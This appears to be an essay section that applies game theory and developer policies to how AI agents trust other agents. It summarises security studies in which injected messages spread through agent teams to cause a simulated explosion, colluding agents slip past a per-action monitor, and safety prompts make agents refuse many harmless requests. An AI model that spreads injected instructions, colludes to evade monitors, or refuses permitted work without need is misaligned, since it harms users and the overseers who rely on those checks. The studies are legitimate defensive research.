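Worst-case play assumes the partner is certainly hostile, and equilibrium play assumes it is certainly selfish. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) allows for anything in between. With a set probability h, the partner does whatever hurts the agent most, and the rest of the time it makes its best reply to the agent's strategy. The agent makes its best reply to that mixture. Unlike an "epsilon-safe strategy", this doesn't limit what the agent can lose, because h is a belief about the partner.

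In the stag hunt, if the agent joins, a selfish partner also joins and a hostile one works solo. The agent then meets a joiner with probability 1 − h, and joining is its best reply as long as h is at most 1/2. If the agent works solo, both types of partner do too, and working solo is its best reply for any h. The stag hunt therefore has two safe equilibria when h is at most 1/2, one cooperative and one solo, and the definition of a safe equilibrium doesn't determine which one the agent should play.

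In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best reply, so h makes no difference. In the game of two conventions, the agent can settle on A if h is at most 2/3, and on B if h is at most 1/3. In the battle of the sexes, the limits are again 2/3 for the agent's own favourite and 1/3 for its partner's. Above 2/3, only the maximin mixture remains in both games. These limits are the break-even rule written in terms of h, because 1 − h is the chance that the partner cooperates.

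Ganzfried's example is a game of chicken in which a driver who yields alone gets −1 and the other driver gets 1. Both get 0 if they both yield, and each gets −10 if they crash. A driver who goes straight instead of yielding gains 1 if the other yields and loses 9 if not, so going straight is better only if the other yields with a probability above 0.9. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver yields 90% of the time. Ganzfried calculates that this strategy is still right as long as the probability that the other driver is hostile is at most 0.1. Above that, the agent should always yield, as a worst-case player would.

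The switch is more gradual in another of his games, where a guard chooses which of three targets to defend. The equilibrium strategy is best until h reaches about 0.31, and the maximin strategy is best from about 0.57. Between those values, a different strategy is best.

Ganzfried suggests setting h from prior beliefs or knowledge of the field, with higher values where lives are at stake, as in driving or national security. He points out that an "irrational" partner may simply value the outcomes differently or be following a different equilibrium. He models such a partner as doing the most harmful thing possible, which overstates the danger from honest confusion. If the agent has data on how partners behave, it can use a forecast instead of the worst case.

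A strategy of this kind is also harder to compute than a worst-case one. Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists but is at least as hard to compute as a Nash equilibrium.

### Betrayal only for profit

In *One for all, all for one*, Ismail (2020) proposes the optimin criterion, which considers the agent's worst case but leaves out moves that would also hurt the partner.

1. Take any agreement the players might reach without a contract. For each player, find the lowest payoff it could get if it kept its side and the other either kept the agreement too or broke it in a way that raised the other's own payoff. This is the agreement's value to that player.
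2. Keep the agreements whose values nobody can improve for one player without lowering them for the other.

The table shows the first step for the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

| Agreement | Payoffs | Can a player gain by breaking it? | Value to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, both join | 4, 4 | No | 4, 4 |
| Stag hunt, both work solo | 2, 2 | No | 2, 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate | 3, 3 | Yes, by defecting | 0, 0 |
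| Prisoner's dilemma, both defect | 1, 1 | No | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, optimin selects an agreement to join because it gives each player 4, the highest payoff in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it selects mutual defection because a partner gains by breaking an agreement to cooperate. It also selects A in the game of two conventions and, as Ismail notes, both ways of matching in the battle of the sexes. These results divide the games as before, into those where trust attracts exploiters and those where it doesn't.

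Optimin also solves Ismail's "trick" problem, in which cautious players gave up payoffs of 3 and 4 to avoid losing 0.01. A player who switched to Trick would get 0, so optimin doesn't count that switch as a danger, and the equilibrium keeps its value.

The criterion is less pessimistic than equilibrium reasoning in the traveller's dilemma. Suppose the two travellers agree to claim 100, with a bonus and penalty of 2. A partner can profit only by claiming 99 instead, which leaves the agent with 97. With a bonus and penalty of r, the lowest single claim that still profits the partner is 101 − r. The agent then gets 101 − 2r, which exceeds the guaranteed 2 until r reaches 50. Ismail finds that only the highest claims satisfy the criterion when r is small and only the lowest when r is large. People's claims also fall as r grows.

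Ismail reports that repeated prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length generally allow cooperation too. Over 100 rounds, two tit-for-tat players each earn 300 if they keep to the strategy. One of them can earn more only by defecting in the last round, which leaves the other with 297, still far more than the 100 it could guarantee itself.

An agent using optimin has no protection against malice or mistakes. In the stag hunt, if a nervous partner works alone, an agent that joins gets 1, although the agreement's "worst case" was 4. The agent also has to know the partner's payoffs to tell which betrayals would be profitable for the partner. Optimin therefore suits dealings with businesses whose interests are easy to see. It suits anonymous partners much less well, and it would be reckless to use it to decide who gets a password.

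### Limits on irreversible acts, cooperation elsewhere

A developer can set fixed limits on acts that could cause a large or permanent loss, and have the agent cooperate by default on everything else. The break-even rule supports this split. When L is a thousand times G, cooperating is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99.9% confident in its partner, and a quick impression of a stranger can't justify that much confidence. When L and G are about the same size, a rough guess about the partner is good enough.

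A limit can also make cooperation easier by reducing how much the agent could lose. Suppose a joint job would earn the agent 10, but the agent has to pay 90 in advance. It should go ahead only if the partner is more than 90% likely to be honest. If it can pay in ten instalments of 9, each after a tenth of the work, a dishonest partner can take only 9, and the threshold drops to 47%.

Askell and colleagues think clear rules are better than judgement under conditions that fit such limits well: when errors are so severe that people need to be able to predict and check what the model does, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would reward people for manipulating the model. For most other matters, they prefer judgement, because rigid rules often fail in unforeseen situations.

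Fixed limits also have drawbacks. They will sometimes block a good deal. A thief who knows that the limit is 9 can take 9, come back under a new name and take another 9, so the agent also needs a limit across all newcomers. And an attacker can build a harmful result out of steps that look harmless one by one. In tests in *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), two colluding agents succeeded 30% of the time with or without a monitor that judged each action separately.

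### What developers ask of their models

Askell and colleagues use "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, such as the companies that build products on it and the people who use them. Another company's agent in a negotiation is not a principal. Claude should be courteous to such agents if they are courteous in return, but doesn't have to follow their instructions and may treat them with suspicion once they are clearly adversarial or mean harm.

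This is nearly the reverse of worst-case play and closer in spirit to tit-for-tat, since Claude begins without suspicion and changes its behaviour in response to evidence. Askell and colleagues also reject the idea that doing less is automatically safe, and write that "failing to be helpful is costly", even if it is sometimes worth it.

They do call for one kind of built-in caution. Claude should be more wary of messages that try to unlock unusual behaviour than of requests to be more careful. The break-even rule gives a reason for this. Claude loses almost nothing by obeying a fake request to stop swearing, so it can comply even if the sender is probably an impostor.

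OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, comes closer to a split default. Under these rules, text from web pages, tools and other outside sources has no authority unless the user or developer grants it some. Before using a tool, the model should consider how trustworthy the counterparty is. It should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and prefer steps it can easily undo. The model and its user should also agree in advance on limits such as a spending cap, a cutoff time and which tools it may use. If the model passes work to other agents, it must make sure they keep to the same limits.

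A model following these rules guards against manipulation and irreversible losses but can still cooperate in many cases. If a user sets a $200 spending limit, the agent can take chances on strangers within that limit because the user has already decided how much it can lose.

The rules do little about losses that fall on the partner. OpenAI's models may pursue only goals that follow from their instructions, so an agent could not decide to accept a worse deal for its user because a stranger would gain more. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the company's general reluctance to go further. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. This worry is reasonable, but it means agents would still play cautiously in the stag hunt's 20% to 50% range, as a self-interested deployer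 would prefer.

### Checking who the partner is

An agent that can identify its partners has less need to guess whether they are cooperative. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes BlockA2A, an agent communication scheme that combines verifiable identities, tamper-resistant records of each agent's actions, and smart contracts (programs that carry out agreed terms automatically). Its users can hold a misbehaving agent to account and revoke its access.

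Each of these features changes the break-even calculation. A lasting identity makes it harder to cheat and return under a new name. Records help the agent tell exploiters from honest partners, which makes suspicion effective. Revocation limits how often the same partner can do damage. A contract that held the payment until the goods arrived would reduce L itself.

They help less where agents meet outside any such scheme. The survey lists secure coordination at scale, without losing efficiency, as an open problem when nobody can assume that the agents are trustworthy or control the channels they use. A scheme can also certify who an agent is without guaranteeing that an attacker hasn't taken it over since.

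### What defences cost in collaboration

Security researchers call what AI agents lose by being cautious the "multi-agent security tax". Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven language-model agents. In each run, an attacker sent one agent a message designed to make the group cause an explosion. Agents that believed the message passed it on in their own words, which spread the attack through the group.

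The researchers compared two defences: adding a safety instruction to every agent's prompt, and giving each agent a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a malicious message about something unrelated. Each defence had a passive version, meant to make agents refuse malicious messages, and an active version, meant to make them also work against the spread of those messages. Separately, the researchers sent agents strange but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted. The table gives averages over five OpenAI models.

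| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The passive instruction prevented an explosion in about 10 more runs out of 100, but it also made agents refuse about 35 more harmless requests out of 100. If one message in a thousand was an attack, the instruction would be worth it only if a successful attack did more than about 3,300 times as much damage as a wrongly refused request. An explosion might easily do that much damage. The figure is rough because one test measured a whole laboratory and the other measured single agents.

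But the active vaccine gave better protection than either instruction, without reducing cooperation. It gave the agents an example of an attack and how to respond to it, whereas the instructions only made them warier in general. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the active instruction stopped every explosion and the active vaccine stopped 94.4% of them, but the instruction cut the acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%, while the vaccine left it at 92.2%. With GPT-3.5, the instructions led to more explosions than no defence.

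Much of the measured tax therefore came from the particular form of caution these agents used. We can infer little about current agents from the exact numbers, since the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the attacks were simple. Accepting odd requests is also only a proxy for working well together, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge.

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also supports the idea that good defences need not hurt performance much. It covers 19 scenarios in which agents have to share some information to do a job. More trust between agents made coordination easier but also led them to reveal too much. The paper proposes two remedies, one of which adds a guardian agent to supervise the others. Both greatly reduced the leaks without much effect on how often agents completed their tasks.

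Hagag and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, in teams of agents that fixed problems in the same software project. An attacker controlled one agent in each team and succeeded 72% of the time when the team had no defence. The two defences below hindered the teams to very different degrees.

| Defence | Attack succeeds | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | – |
| A second model summarises all outside text before the agent sees it | 48% | 9.2 percentage points fewer problems solved |
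| A monitor checks each action and can block it | 12% | At least one wrongly blocked action in 28% of tasks, but no measurable loss of solved problems |

Summarising outside text removed useful details along with the dangerous ones, which hurt the teams in every task, with or without an attacker. The monitor made many mistakes, but an agent could try another approach when the monitor blocked its action. When the researchers made the monitor less strict, the false alarms disappeared, but attacks succeeded 30% of the time.

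Developers can't assume that a defence with few drawbacks in one system will have as few, or work as well, in another. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, researchers varied the agents' roles, their memory and who could talk to whom, across six models. No arrangement was safe in every setting, and the safest one in one setting was the riskiest in another. Security also didn't track how well a system performed its ordinary tasks.

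The monitor's wrong refusals do little harm because the blocked agent can try again. In a software team, it still has the same job and teammates a moment later, so it loses only a little time. But a stranger whom an agent wrongly refuses in a one-off deal may go elsewhere, and then all of G is lost.
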